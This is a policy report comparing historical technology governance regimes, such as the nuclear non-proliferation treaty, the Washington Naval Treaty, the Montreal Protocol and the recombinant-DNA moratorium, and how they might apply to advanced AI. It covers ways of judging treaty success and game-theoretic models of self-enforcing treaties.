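# Which technology governance regimes succeeded, why, and how advanced AI compares

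## What is a technology governance regime, and which ones are compared here?

A technology governance regime is the set of rules, institutions and shared expectations that states, firms or scientists use to govern a technology. Some regimes rest on a treaty, such as the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Others rest on a national statute, or only on a published request from scientists to their colleagues. Prohibitions on poisoned weapons go back to antiquity, but modern attempts began in 1868, when states meeting in St Petersburg renounced small exploding projectiles. In 1899 a conference at The Hague added declarations on expanding bullets, gas-filled projectiles and weapons dropped from balloons. Over the following century governments adopted rules for warships, aircraft, nuclear weapons and industrial chemicals, and biologists adopted rules for their own experiments.

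Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived interest in that record. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has suggested an international body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and others have asked for a halt to some AI research, as geneticists once did for some of their own work. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study, collects several such proposals. Each relies on the assumptions that an earlier regime worked and that AI resembles the technology that regime governed.

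### What counts as a regime

The standard definition of a regime comes from international relations. Krasner (1982), in *Structural causes and regime consequences*, defined a regime by four elements: principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures. In the field that a regime covers, these bring the participants to share expectations about how each of them will act. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes or right conduct. Norms are general standards of behaviour, defined by rights and obligations. Rules prescribe or forbid specific actions. Decision-making procedures determine how the parties make decisions together.

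The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has all four. Its principle is that the spread of nuclear weapons makes nuclear war more likely. Its norm is that states without nuclear weapons do not acquire them and get access to peaceful nuclear technology. One of its rules requires safeguards, which are IAEA inspections to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Its main procedure is a review conference every five years, as the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs explains in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*.

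Krasner's definition emphasises expectations, which a regime can have without a treaty. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed attempts to restrain weapons from ancient times to the present and concluded that an agreement's legal status has little or no bearing on whether it works. States have broken binding treaties in wartime, but they have complied with the Australia Group, an informal arrangement of 1985 that restricts exports useful for making chemical or biological weapons. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union each cancelled their anti-satellite weapons programmes without any agreement.

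That last example also shows why a regime can be hard to identify. Two countries may forgo a weapon because each expects the other to do the same, or because neither much wants it. The behaviour looks the same from outside, but only the first case is a regime, because it rests on shared expectations. If we counted every regularity in behaviour as a regime, we would find regimes everywhere and could not ask what they achieve.

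Krasner identified three positions on whether regimes achieve anything. Conventional structural theorists regard them as ineffectual at best, because power and interest settle what states do. Grotians, named after the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius, see regimes as an integral part of the international system. Modified structuralists hold that regimes matter only under certain constrained conditions. Looking for the conditions of success, as this report does, is closest to the modified view, because it assumes that regimes sometimes make a difference.

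Krasner was writing about relations between states. The definition at the head of this section is wider because companies, researchers and national regulators also govern technologies.

### Four forms

Scharre and Lamberth classify arms control by the stage it restricts: access to the underlying technology, development and stockpiling of the weapon, the quantity a state may hold, or use in war. Civilian technologies require two more instruments, licences and limits that researchers set for themselves. The regimes compared here fall into four main groups, based on what they require of the people they bind.

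A ban forbids a class of objects or acts. Under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), for example, states agree never to develop, make, stockpile or keep biological weapons. Bans can apply at different stages. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited only the use of biological weapons, so states could still stockpile them. The BWC applies earlier, from development onward. It still allows peaceful work in biology, and UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* lists among the treaty's articles a right to take part in the exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes.

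Some bans prohibit only one way of using an otherwise lawful weapon. Between the world wars, the naval powers agreed that a submarine must warn a merchant ship before attacking it and provide for the safety of its crew. They could still build submarines and sink warships without warning. Scharre and Lamberth distinguish such rules on use from complete bans. Any use of a weapon breaches a complete ban, but someone has to judge the circumstances, often in the middle of a war, to decide whether it breaches a rule on use.

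A treaty can also limit a weapon's numbers or spread without abolishing it. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited numbers by holding the large warships of Britain, the United States, Japan, Italy and France to tonnages in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. The NPT is a non-proliferation regime, which restricts who may acquire a technology but does not abolish it. It is unequal by design, since five of its 191 members are recognised nuclear-weapon states and the rest have agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. Such a regime also needs tools beyond the treaty text. A history of nuclear non-proliferation by Rosenthal and Stern, excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, distinguishes tools that reduce a state's capability to build a bomb, such as secrecy and export controls, from those that reduce its incentive to build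 one, such as security alliances and the threat of sanctions.

A licensing regime requires an authority's permission before anyone uses or sells a product. The American Air Commerce Act of 1926 set one up for civil aviation, requiring licences for pilots and airworthiness certificates for aircraft. According to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), today's American aviation regulator, failure to apply carried a $500 fine, and the government issued its first certificate for an aircraft type to the Buhl Airster on 29 March 1927. Unlike a ban, licensing allows applicants to get permission. It puts the burden of proof on them, and the authority needs a way to tell safe products from unsafe ones.

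Self-governance means limits that researchers or developers set for themselves without legal compulsion. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues published a letter urging researchers to hold off from two types of recombinant-DNA experiment, which join DNA from different sources, until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. One type gave bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already carry. The other linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that the scientists asked only for caution in a third type, which joined animal DNA to plasmids. The halt they called for was a moratorium, meaning that it was temporary and tied to stated questions, and it carried no penalty. *Trust in Science*, a paper on the gene-editing tool CRISPR–Cas9, finds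 the same sequence in the later debate over editing human embryos: informal talks among peers, then a published call for restraint, then a larger conference.

Most regimes combine more than one form. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, phases down the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries outside the treaty and requires its members to license imports and exports, according to the UN Environment Programme's *The Montreal Protocol*. American controls on encryption, the software and hardware that scramble messages, aimed to limit its spread, but in practice they required companies to apply for licences. The table below gives each regime's main form and notes the mixtures.

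### The twelve cases

| Case | Date | Form | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interwar submarine rules | 1922–1936 | Ban on one use | Submarines must warn merchant ships and provide for their crews before sinking them |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1922 | Limit on numbers | Five naval powers keep their large warships within fixed tonnages |
| Aviation licensing (United States) | 1926 | Licensing | Civil pilots and aircraft need federal approval to fly in interstate or foreign commerce |
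| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1968, in force 1970 | Limit on spread | States without nuclear weapons do not acquire them and accept inspections |
| Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) | 1972, in force 1975 | Ban | States do not develop, make or keep biological or toxin weapons |
| Recombinant-DNA moratorium | 1974 | Self-governance | Scientists put off two types of experiment until they have assessed the hazards |
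| Montreal Protocol | 1987, in force 1989 | Staged ban, with licensing of trade | States phase down nearly 100 chemicals that deplete the ozone layer |
| Encryption export controls (United States) | Cold War to 2000 | Limit on spread, through licences | Companies need a government licence to sell strong encryption abroad |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) | 1993 | Ban | States do not develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and accept inspections |
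| Blinding-laser ban | 1995 | Ban | Armed forces do not use lasers designed to blind people permanently |
| Mine Ban Treaty | 1997 | Ban | States do not make, stockpile, transfer or use antipersonnel mines |
| Norm against editing heritable human genomes | 2015 onwards | Self-governance, with national laws | Scientists do not start pregnancies with embryos whose DNA they have edited |

This report compares twelve hand-picked regimes, not a representative sample. Seven concern weapons, because weapons have the longest record of attempted restraint. The other five add features that the weapons cases mostly lack: commercial products, regulators who approve those products one by one, and researchers who act before any government does.

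The table omits proposals that nobody adopted. In 1899 Russia proposed a ban on submarines, which the other delegates voted down. In 1946 the US Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have given a United Nations authority ownership of all mining, refining and production of the raw materials for atomic energy. The table also omits the much larger number of technologies that no one tried to restrain; Scharre and Lamberth call arms control the exception rather than the rule. The cases can therefore help explain why some regimes held and others broke down, but they are weaker evidence about why regimes form.

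### Nine candidate conditions

A condition for success is a feature of the technology, the actors or the politics that scholars believe makes a regime more likely to work. Nine recur often enough to be worth testing:

- Few key actors: agreement is easier to reach and keep when only a handful of states or firms could defeat the regime by refusing to join.
- Limited military utility: states give up a weapon more readily when it offers little advantage over the alternatives open to the same force.
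- Separable uses: a restriction costs less when it can stop the harmful use of a technology and leave the beneficial ones alone.
- Verifiable compliance: parties accept limits on themselves when satellites, inspectors or other means show them whether everyone else is keeping to the same limits.
- Testability before release: an authority can approve or refuse a product sensibly only if tests reveal its dangers before the public meets them.
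- Industry support: companies that expect to gain from a rule, or to lose little, will help to write it and carry it out instead of fighting it.
- Available substitutes: users and manufacturers let go of a technology sooner when something else does the same job at a tolerable price.
- Great-power backing: a powerful state can pay for a regime, press others to join and punish those who cheat.
- Scientific agreement: governments act with more confidence when experts agree on what causes the harm and how serious it is.

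The conditions come from largely separate literatures. Military utility, verification and the number of actors come from writing on arms control. Scharre and Lamberth group their factors under desirability and feasibility. Desirability weighs a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness. Feasibility covers clear rules, the practical ability to comply, verification and the number of states needed. They build on the work of legal scholars Sean Watts, who proposed six criteria, and Rebecca Crootof, who proposed eight. Crootof adds that it matters which states join as well as how many, since a ban has little effect if the states that make or use the weapon don't join.

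Scholars of environmental politics put more weight on industry, substitutes and scientific agreement, often with the ozone treaty in mind. Those who study regulators and the products they license look at testing before release, and science policy scholars study what holds a research community to a shared norm. Vermeer, who compared nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, stresses consensus on norms, the greater difficulty of governing non-physical things, and relations between government and the private sector. Krasner's causes of regimes are broader still: self-interest, political power, norms and principles, custom, and knowledge. Great-power backing and scientific agreement can be read as forms of power and knowledge.

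Scholars in each of these fields rarely test the conditions proposed in the others. Scharre and Lamberth's scheme has no counterpart to a manufacturer's profits or a trial before sale, and scholars of the ozone treaty have had little reason to ask about military utility. Scholars have therefore tended to support each condition with the kind of case that first suggested it. Sometimes different fields use different names for the same idea. An environmental economist would use the term "substitute" for "dazzlers", lasers that blind a person only temporarily and do much the same job on the battlefield as blinding lasers. Scharre and Lamberth argue that militaries could accept the ban on blinding lasers partly because it permits dazzlers.

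Two of Scharre and Lamberth's factors, horribleness and clarity, are on the list under other names. Horribleness falls under military utility, as its counterweight, and clarity falls under separable uses. Scharre and Lamberth adopt the strategist Thomas Schelling's observation that "no gas" is a simple rule and "some gas" is not. "No gas" is simple because there is no permitted use to distinguish from a forbidden one.

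Nine conditions are a lot for twelve cases, and several of them tend to occur together. During the Cold War, for example, the few states whose consent mattered were also the great powers, so statistics can't separate the effect of needing only a few states from the effect of those states being powerful. The argument therefore has to rest on grading the outcomes first and then comparing the cases closely.

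### What advanced AI means

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose models and the systems built on them. Each model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a developer sets by training the model on large amounts of text and other data. The same model can write software, answer medical questions or, with access to other programs, work through a long task as an agent. Training and running a model takes compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Some developers keep the weights on their own machines and sell access to the model, while others release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

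A regime for advanced AI could act on chips, on weights, on a company's decision to release a model, or on particular uses, and a condition that holds for one of these may fail for another. For example, an inspector can visit a data centre but not a set of weights, which is a file. Scharre and Lamberth liken AI in general to electricity or the internal combustion engine, and doubt that a rule of "no AI" could ever be as clear as "no gas". Advanced AI is easier to define than AI in general because it excludes things like spam filters and the guidance software in older missiles, but the models that remain are still general-purpose.

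## How can anyone tell whether a regime succeeded?

People call a regime successful when its members keep the rules, when the rules have changed what its members do, or when the original problem has gone away. A regime can do well on one of these and badly on the others. For example, governments that joined the Helsinki Protocol of 1985 promised to cut their emissions of sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain, by 30 per cent between 1980 and 1993. Bulgaria complied, with a cut of 31 per cent. But the expert whom Helm and Sprinz (1999) consulted estimated that it would have cut emissions by 30 per cent without any treaty, so the protocol hardly changed its behaviour. Helm and Sprinz also calculated that a Bulgarian cut of 73 per cent would have been best for Europe as a whole, so most of the problem remained.

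Compliance is the easiest of the three to check, because it only requires comparing a state's conduct with the text of the treaty. The other two require an estimate of what would have happened without the treaty. Sulphur emissions in Eastern Europe fell sharply in the decade after the Helsinki Protocol, but the region's economies also collapsed in those years, so the emissions figures alone don't show how much of the fall was due to the protocol.

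### Why high compliance can mislead

In the early 1990s, scholars including the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes reported that states generally keep their international agreements, even with little threat of punishment. They argued that breaches usually result from ambiguous wording, a lack of administrative capacity or unexpected social and economic change, so consultation and technical help should work better than sanctions.

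Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states mostly comply with treaties but disputed what others had concluded from this. They compared the reasoning to that of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the district's orchestras. She counts the mistakes at concerts, finds few, and concludes that rehearsals don't matter, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating rules they expect to break.

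Downs and colleagues therefore proposed looking at a treaty's depth, meaning how much its rules change what states would otherwise have done. By that standard, several famous arms agreements were shallow. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), signed in 1972, froze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers, but the United States had none under construction at the time and the Soviet Union could finish those it was building. SALT II would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Perfect compliance with either agreement is therefore weak evidence of restraint. The Washington Naval Treaty was far more ambitious, and its members broke it more often.

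In a simple model of two trading countries, deeper treaties need more enforcement because the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from the treaty as the agreed tariff cut gets larger. Each country starts with a tariff of 100 per cent, and the two agree on equal cuts. A threat to suspend the deal for two periods is enough to sustain a cut of 5 per cent, but even a threat to suspend it for ever can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. Changing the model's assumptions, which include an interest rate of 5 per cent, would change these figures but not the need for stronger enforcement as cuts get deeper.

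One reply is that shallow rules can deepen later. Governments sometimes plan for this by signing a framework treaty and adding stricter protocols to it. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* gives the example of the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, whose members added a protocol on illicit trade in 2012. Downs and colleagues agreed that regimes can deepen, but in their best examples enforcement grew at the same time. When governments turned the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) into the World Trade Organization (WTO), they lowered more trade barriers and made retaliation against violators almost automatic.

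Oil tankers are a similar case. From 1954 to 1978 governments limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged three to thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required costly separate ballast tanks and allowed ports to detain or turn away ships without the right certificate. Shipowners complied almost perfectly, even though the new rule was more burdensome. However, Downs and colleagues conceded that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have led to more cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined.

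### The Oslo-Potsdam measure

Depth describes what a treaty requires. To score what a regime achieved, Helm and Sprinz, working in Potsdam, built on ideas by the Oslo political scientist Arild Underdal and proposed a formula:

effectiveness = (actual outcome − no-regime outcome) / (best collective outcome − no-regime outcome)

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the regime delivered. It normally runs from 0, where the regime changed nothing, to 1, where it did everything a perfect regime could have done. Helm and Sprinz rejected the treaty's own target as the upper limit, because negotiators could then earn a high score by setting an easy target.

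Suppose that a group of countries would emit 100 million tonnes of a pollutant a year without a regime. With the regime they emit 70 million, and the best collective outcome is 40 million. The score is (70 − 100) / (40 − 100), or 0.5. Now suppose that the estimate of 100 was wrong. Nothing about the actual emissions changes, but the score does:

| Estimated emissions without the regime (million tonnes) | Calculation | Score |
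|---|---|---|
| 120 | −50 / −80 | 0.63 |
| 100 | −30 / −60 | 0.50 |
| 80 | −10 / −40 | 0.25 |
| 70 | 0 / −30 | 0 |

If the true no-regime figure were 60 million, the score would be −0.5, meaning the regime had made things worse. So people who agree on every measured fact can still disagree about whether a regime worked.

Helm and Sprinz gave the Helsinki Protocol a score of 0.39. European countries together cut sulphur emissions by 49 per cent, compared with an estimated 41 per cent without the regime and 62 per cent in the best collective outcome. A parallel agreement on nitrogen oxides scored 0.31. The no-regime figures for sulphur came from interviews with officials, environmental groups and academics in ten countries, and from the estimates of one long-standing expert, who was the only source for the remaining countries. That expert was also the only source for the nitrogen oxides figures,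 and Helm and Sprinz advised caution.

Helm and Sprinz derived the best collective outcome from game theory. A country acting alone cuts its pollution until removing one more tonne would cost as much as the damage that tonne does at home. In the collective optimum, it also counts the damage done abroad, so it cuts more. Helm and Sprinz therefore used the no-regime estimate to infer how much each government cares about damage at home, and from this they calculated what the governments would do if they acted as one. Any error in the no-regime estimate carries over into the estimate of the collective optimum.

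The political scientist Oran Young objected that such games often have several possible outcomes without a regime, and that assuming no coordination at all, the worst case, makes regimes look better than they are. He added that people disagree about what is collectively best, and that the score leaves out learning and side effects. *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness* (Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal, 2003) accepted the point about several outcomes and replied that states may cooperate to some extent without a regime and that game theory can allow for this. *Determining Regime Effectiveness* (Young, 2003) still considered both ends of the scale unsolved. *Dealing with the temporal domain of regime effectiveness* (Grundig, 2012) added that the measure handles time inadequately, which matters for any regime that starts shallow and deepens.

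Most weapons cannot be measured in a common unit, as sulphur can in tonnes, and governments disagree about whether the best outcome is to have no such weapons or a stable balance of them. The formula is still useful for weapons, because anyone who uses it to claim a success must state what would have happened without the regime.

### A statistical test of many treaties

Another approach is to pool the results of many studies, as Steven Hoffman and colleagues did in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022). Hoffman writes in an article for Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. Only 82 of these gave enough detail to be combined statistically in a meta-analysis, and the team analysed 53 treaties, as co-author Mathieu Poirier told Nautilus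 in *Do International Treaties Work?*.

The original studies measured different things, from trade flows to child labour, so the team converted each result into a z-statistic. This is the estimate divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. The conversion makes the results comparable, but a z-statistic grows with the amount of data as well as the size of the effect, so it is better evidence that an effect exists than of how large it is.

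Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. Some results were the opposite of what was intended. For example, the Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic reward because they face few consequences for breaking them.

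The team also compared four design features: enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, and procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement mechanisms were associated with better results. Trade treaties worked with or without enforcement. Treaties negotiated in smaller forums did better, and effects were larger when researchers measured them from a treaty's signing rather than from later legal stages. Poirier and Hoffman infer that the negotiations themselves may change behaviour.

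The enforcement result fits the argument of Downs and colleagues. It is less likely to be a chance finding because the team planned the comparison in advance, in its protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*. But it is still a correlation, and states may put sanctions in treaties mainly where they already expect to comply. Even in trade, where the evidence is richest, studies disagree. *Does the WTO Promote Trade?*, a meta-analysis of 2,547 estimates from 71 papers, reports a positive average effect, but the estimates vary widely in size and even in sign.

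These findings apply only in part to dangerous technologies. Few of the 53 treaties govern a technology, and the team excluded agreements between two countries, which ruled out most of the nuclear arms agreements between Washington and Moscow. Four of the twelve cases compared here (aviation licensing, encryption controls and the two sets of limits that biologists set for themselves) are not treaties. Poirier and Hoffman also acknowledge that researchers have studied many treaties too little to show any benefit, so an average effect of zero for security treaties is weak evidence against any particular one. The result on transparency also calls for caution, because it combines human rights reporting with quite different kinds of monitoring.

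### Kennedy's forecast as a baseline

The best-known counterfactual in arms control is a warning by President John F. Kennedy. At a news conference on 21 March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, he feared there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) notes that he then raised his figure for the 1970s to "15 or 20 or 25". Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and supporters of the NPT often credit the treaty with the difference.

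Kennedy's forecast was about what would happen if negotiations to ban nuclear tests failed, not about a world without the NPT, which did not yet exist. *Nuclear Proliferation Is Slow but Frightening* (RealClearWorld, 2021) quotes the forecast with its condition, "unless we are successful". The United States signed a partial test ban less than five months later, which changed the conditions the forecast assumed.

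The dates are a bigger problem. Kennedy feared there would be ten nuclear powers by 1970, the year the NPT came into force. History News Network counts five at that point, or six with Israel, which most historians believe had a bomb by then. The forecast was therefore about twice the actual number before the treaty could bind anyone. The treaty's rules can't explain that gap, though the negotiations or American pressure on allies may explain part of it.

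Other proliferation forecasts were wrong too. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, reviewed forecasts by intelligence agencies and independent experts since the start of the Cold War and found that they were persistently inaccurate and mostly too pessimistic. Some may have failed because they alarmed governments into acting, but that can't be assumed of all of them. Agreement among forecasters is also weak evidence that the forecasts would otherwise have come true. Pelopidas (2011) argues that American experts and policy makers shared one view of nuclear history, a "proliferation paradigm", so their estimates were not independent.

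The Oslo-Potsdam score depends heavily on how many countries would have the bomb today without the regime. Nine have it now, and suppose the best achievable outcome was to stay at the five nuclear states of 1970. The score is then 11/15, or 0.73, if 20 countries would otherwise have the bomb, but 3/7, or 0.43, if only 12 would. A fairer baseline than Kennedy's would come from examining why each country that considered or began a weapons programme stopped.

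### Selection bias in both directions

Comparing a treaty's members with non-members still requires a baseline, because states choose whether to join. Those that join may already have planned to do what the treaty requires, so the comparison can overstate its effect. Simmons and Hopkins (2005) tried to correct for this by matching states that joined a treaty with similar states that did not, and still found a substantial effect. Trends over time can also mislead. Chilton and Posner (2018) warn in *Treaties and Human Rights* that two measures that both rise over time, such as ratifications and human rights scores, will look connected even if neither affects the other. By contrast, *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* points out that insincere members can make a useful treaty look useless, because some governments ratify only to join an organisation or deflect criticism.

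Another bias affects which cases scholars study. Weapons that states built despite attempts to stop them are well known, but a technology that nobody pursued leaves few traces. *Paths Untaken* (2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, surveys candidate cases of restraint and argues that holding back from a technology is more common than people tend to assume. If so, a list of famous treaties will understate how often restraint works.

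Many abandoned technologies were too expensive or did not work, so abandonment alone does not show restraint. The United States spent about fifteen years trying to develop a nuclear-powered bomber and cancelled it in 1961. Engineers had not found a light enough way to shield the crew from the reactor, and long-range missiles could do the same job. Counting that as restraint would overstate how often governance has worked. Cost and restraint aren't always easy to separate, though, because regulation and public opposition can make a technology expensive. A convincing case of restraint needs evidence that someone wanted the technology, could probably have had it, and gave it up at least partly because of a rule or a shared expectation.

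### Four grades

Each of the twelve cases gets one of four grades, based on the record up to December 2026, because the evidence is too uneven to support scores between 0 and 1.

| Grade | Test |
|---|---|
| Durable | The regime changed behaviour and still holds, without serious exceptions |
| Partial | The regime changed behaviour and still holds, but with serious exceptions |
| Temporary | The regime changed behaviour for a time and then ended or broke down |
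| Failed | Behaviour was about what it would have been without the regime |

The first test is whether the regime changed behaviour. A regime has failed if its rule made no difference, even if every member complies perfectly. If behaviour did change, the second test is whether the regime still holds, and the third is whether any exceptions are serious. An exception is serious if an important producer or user stays outside the regime, or if a member carries on the forbidden activity on a scale that matters. Isolated breaches that other members detect and correct are not serious exceptions. Calling a regime "temporary" is not always a criticism, because a moratorium is meant to end.

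When sources support different counterfactuals, we base the grade on the one with better evidence and note the disagreement beside it. The grade covers only whether a regime changed behaviour, not whether it solved the underlying problem, since a regime can change what its members do and still be too small for the problem. On this scale the NPT can be graded no higher than partial, regardless of how many countries it is estimated to have stopped from getting nuclear weapons, because four countries beyond the recognised five now have them.

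## Do regimes work better when only a few actors matter?

Of the nine conditions, a small number of key actors has the most developed theory behind it. The theory starts with what economists call free riding. One country's restraint, such as no longer releasing a pollutant that crosses borders, often benefits countries that do nothing, so each country is tempted to leave the effort to the others. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that self-interested people will not pursue a common goal unless their group is "quite small" or something such as coercion makes them. In a small group, each member gets a larger share of the benefit and can see that its own contribution matters. Olson's claim became known as the zero contribution thesis, according to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom.

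### A model of a self-enforcing treaty

Nobody can force a sovereign state to join a treaty, so a treaty lasts only if its members prefer staying in to leaving. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, worked out how many members such a treaty can keep. The simplest version of his model has N identical countries. A country that restrains itself loses c, but its restraint benefits every country, itself included, by b. If z countries restrain themselves, each of them gets bz − c and each of the others gets bz. Because c is greater than b, no country restrains itself alone, but because c is less than N × b, every country would be better off if all of them did than if none did.

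Countries first decide whether to sign. The signatories then choose together whether to restrain themselves, while each of the other countries decides alone. With k signatories, restraint is worthwhile for the group only if bk is at least c, so the size of the stable coalition is the smallest whole number at or above c/b.

Suppose there are ten countries, with b = 1 and c = 3.5. Four countries join. Each gets 4 − 3.5 = 0.5, and each of the six outsiders gets 4. If one member left, the other three would each get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 by continuing, so they would stop. The country that left would then fall from 0.5 to 0. If a fifth country joined, it would get 5 − 3.5 = 1.5, but it gets 4 by staying out. So no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

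Total welfare is 4 × 0.5 + 6 × 4 = 26. If all ten countries took part, each would get 6.5 and the total would be 65, so the treaty delivers 40 per cent of what is possible. This share falls as the number of countries grows, because the coalition stays at four:

| Countries | Members of the stable treaty | Total welfare with the treaty | Total welfare if all took part | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
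| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 10 | 4 | 26 | 65 | 40% |
| 50 | 4 | 186 | 2,325 | 8% |
| 200 | 4 | 786 | 39,300 | 2% |

The table supports Olson, but the size of a "small" group depends on c/b. If restraint cost 9.5 instead of 3.5, all ten countries would join, because losing one member would make restraint pointless for the rest, but their total gain would be only 5. In one of Barrett's examples, all 150 countries take part, but each gains only 1. He concluded that a worldwide treaty can sustain itself only when there is little to gain from it.

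The countries could instead threaten that if one stops, all will stop for ever. But if one of the ten stopped, the other nine would get 5.5 each by continuing and nothing by stopping too, so they would want to renegotiate. Barrett also studied a game that repeats indefinitely, in which countries can make only threats they would still want to carry out. In this simple version, the limit on full cooperation was the same.

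Barrett's model also bears on the Chayeses' dispute with Downs and colleagues over whether treaties need enforcement. He assumed, as the Chayeses would, that members always keep their promises, but six of the ten countries still stay outside the treaty.

Other economists have questioned how general this result is. *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) showed that it depends on how costs rise as countries cut more pollution. If countries can switch to a different technology as they cut, a stable coalition can be any size, even when the gains are large. Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* notes that the average environmental agreement has 25 members. He suggests that this is because most agreements limit emissions but let each country decide how much to invest in clean technology. If one country stays out, the others sign only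 a short agreement while they wait for it to return. Countries invest less under short agreements, which also hurts the one that stayed out. Karp and Simon cite laboratory experiments that moderately support the prediction of low participation, but another experiment, which followed Barrett's assumptions closely, found very little support for his predictions.

The model fits weapons less well than pollution. A country that keeps building warships while its rivals stop also becomes stronger than they are. A single large country outside the agreement can therefore make restraint too dangerous for everyone else, so who the actors are matters as much as how many there are.

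### Three ways of counting actors

The "actors" in a regime can mean the parties to the treaty, the states able to build the technology, or the firms that control a necessary input. These numbers can be very different. The NPT has 191 parties, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons. The number of states able to build them is in between. Rosenthal and Stern, in the compilation by AI Safety Fundamentals, write that most developed states have the means to acquire them.

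The number of parties to a treaty is the easiest count to look up but usually the least informative, since many parties could never have built the weapon. A ban or a limit on numbers depends mainly on the states able to build the weapon, while a non-proliferation regime also depends on suppliers. Rosenthal and Stern argue that export controls work only if all relevant suppliers apply the same rules, because buyers will otherwise go to the least strict one. Supply can be concentrated even when a technology is widely used. Only a few companies made ozone-depleting chemicals, and only a few now make the leading AI chips.

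Scharre and Lamberth give two reasons why only a few states may need to agree. Military power may be concentrated in a few states, as it was in the Cold War, or the technology may be too difficult for most states to build. These conditions can end as power shifts or the technology becomes cheaper.

### The naval treaties, 1922 to 1936

The Washington Naval Treaty is a good test of whether regimes work better when only a few actors matter, because its five members were nearly all the states that could build the capital ships it limited. These ships, battleships and battlecruisers, took years to build and needed specialised shipyards, guns and armour. Of the other possible builders, Germany was restricted by the Versailles peace treaty and Russia was in ruins after its civil war.

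The conference opened on 12 November 1921. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, proposed a ten-year halt to building capital ships, the scrapping of those under construction, and a fixed ratio of 10:10:6 between the American, British and Japanese fleets. 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, calls this proposal an "anchor" for the rest of the talks. Hughes offered to give up 15 American ships under construction and 15 older ones, and said what he wanted from Britain and Japan in return. The table compares his proposal with the agreed cuts and with the limits in the treaty. The figures for the proposal and the cuts come from Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012), and the limits come from the treaty's text, His Majesty's Stationery Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924).

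| Country | Cuts that Hughes proposed (tons) | Cuts agreed (tons) | Long-term limit on capital ships (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 846,000 | 771,000 | 525,000 |
| Britain | 583,000 | 591,000 | 525,000 |
| Japan | 449,000 | 415,000 | 315,000 |
| France | – | – | 175,000 |
| Italy | – | – | 175,000 |

The five powers signed in under three months. Each of the three largest had something to gain. Hughes knew that Congress would not pay for a vigorous naval build-up. Japan's navy minister saw an advantage in limits that also bound the other powers, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Japan accepted a smaller fleet, and in return the United States and Britain agreed not to build new bases or fortifications on most of their Pacific islands. The historian Arthur Tiedemann, quoted in Arms Control Wonk, argued that this protected the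 home territories of both Japan and the United States but left Japan in control of East Asian waters.

The treaty had no inspections, but the powers had to tell each other when they laid down a replacement ship and how large it was. They also promised not to build warships above the treaty's size limits for other countries and not to transfer their own, so outsiders could not get around the limits by buying from them. At first the powers complied, scrapping old ships and abandoning most of those under construction.

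The treaty then redirected some of the rivalry to other ships. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many cruisers a navy could have, and the powers began a race to build large ones. The powers did give up battleships they had already started, so Arms Control Wonk goes too far when it cites the cruiser race to call the ten-year naval holiday a fiction.

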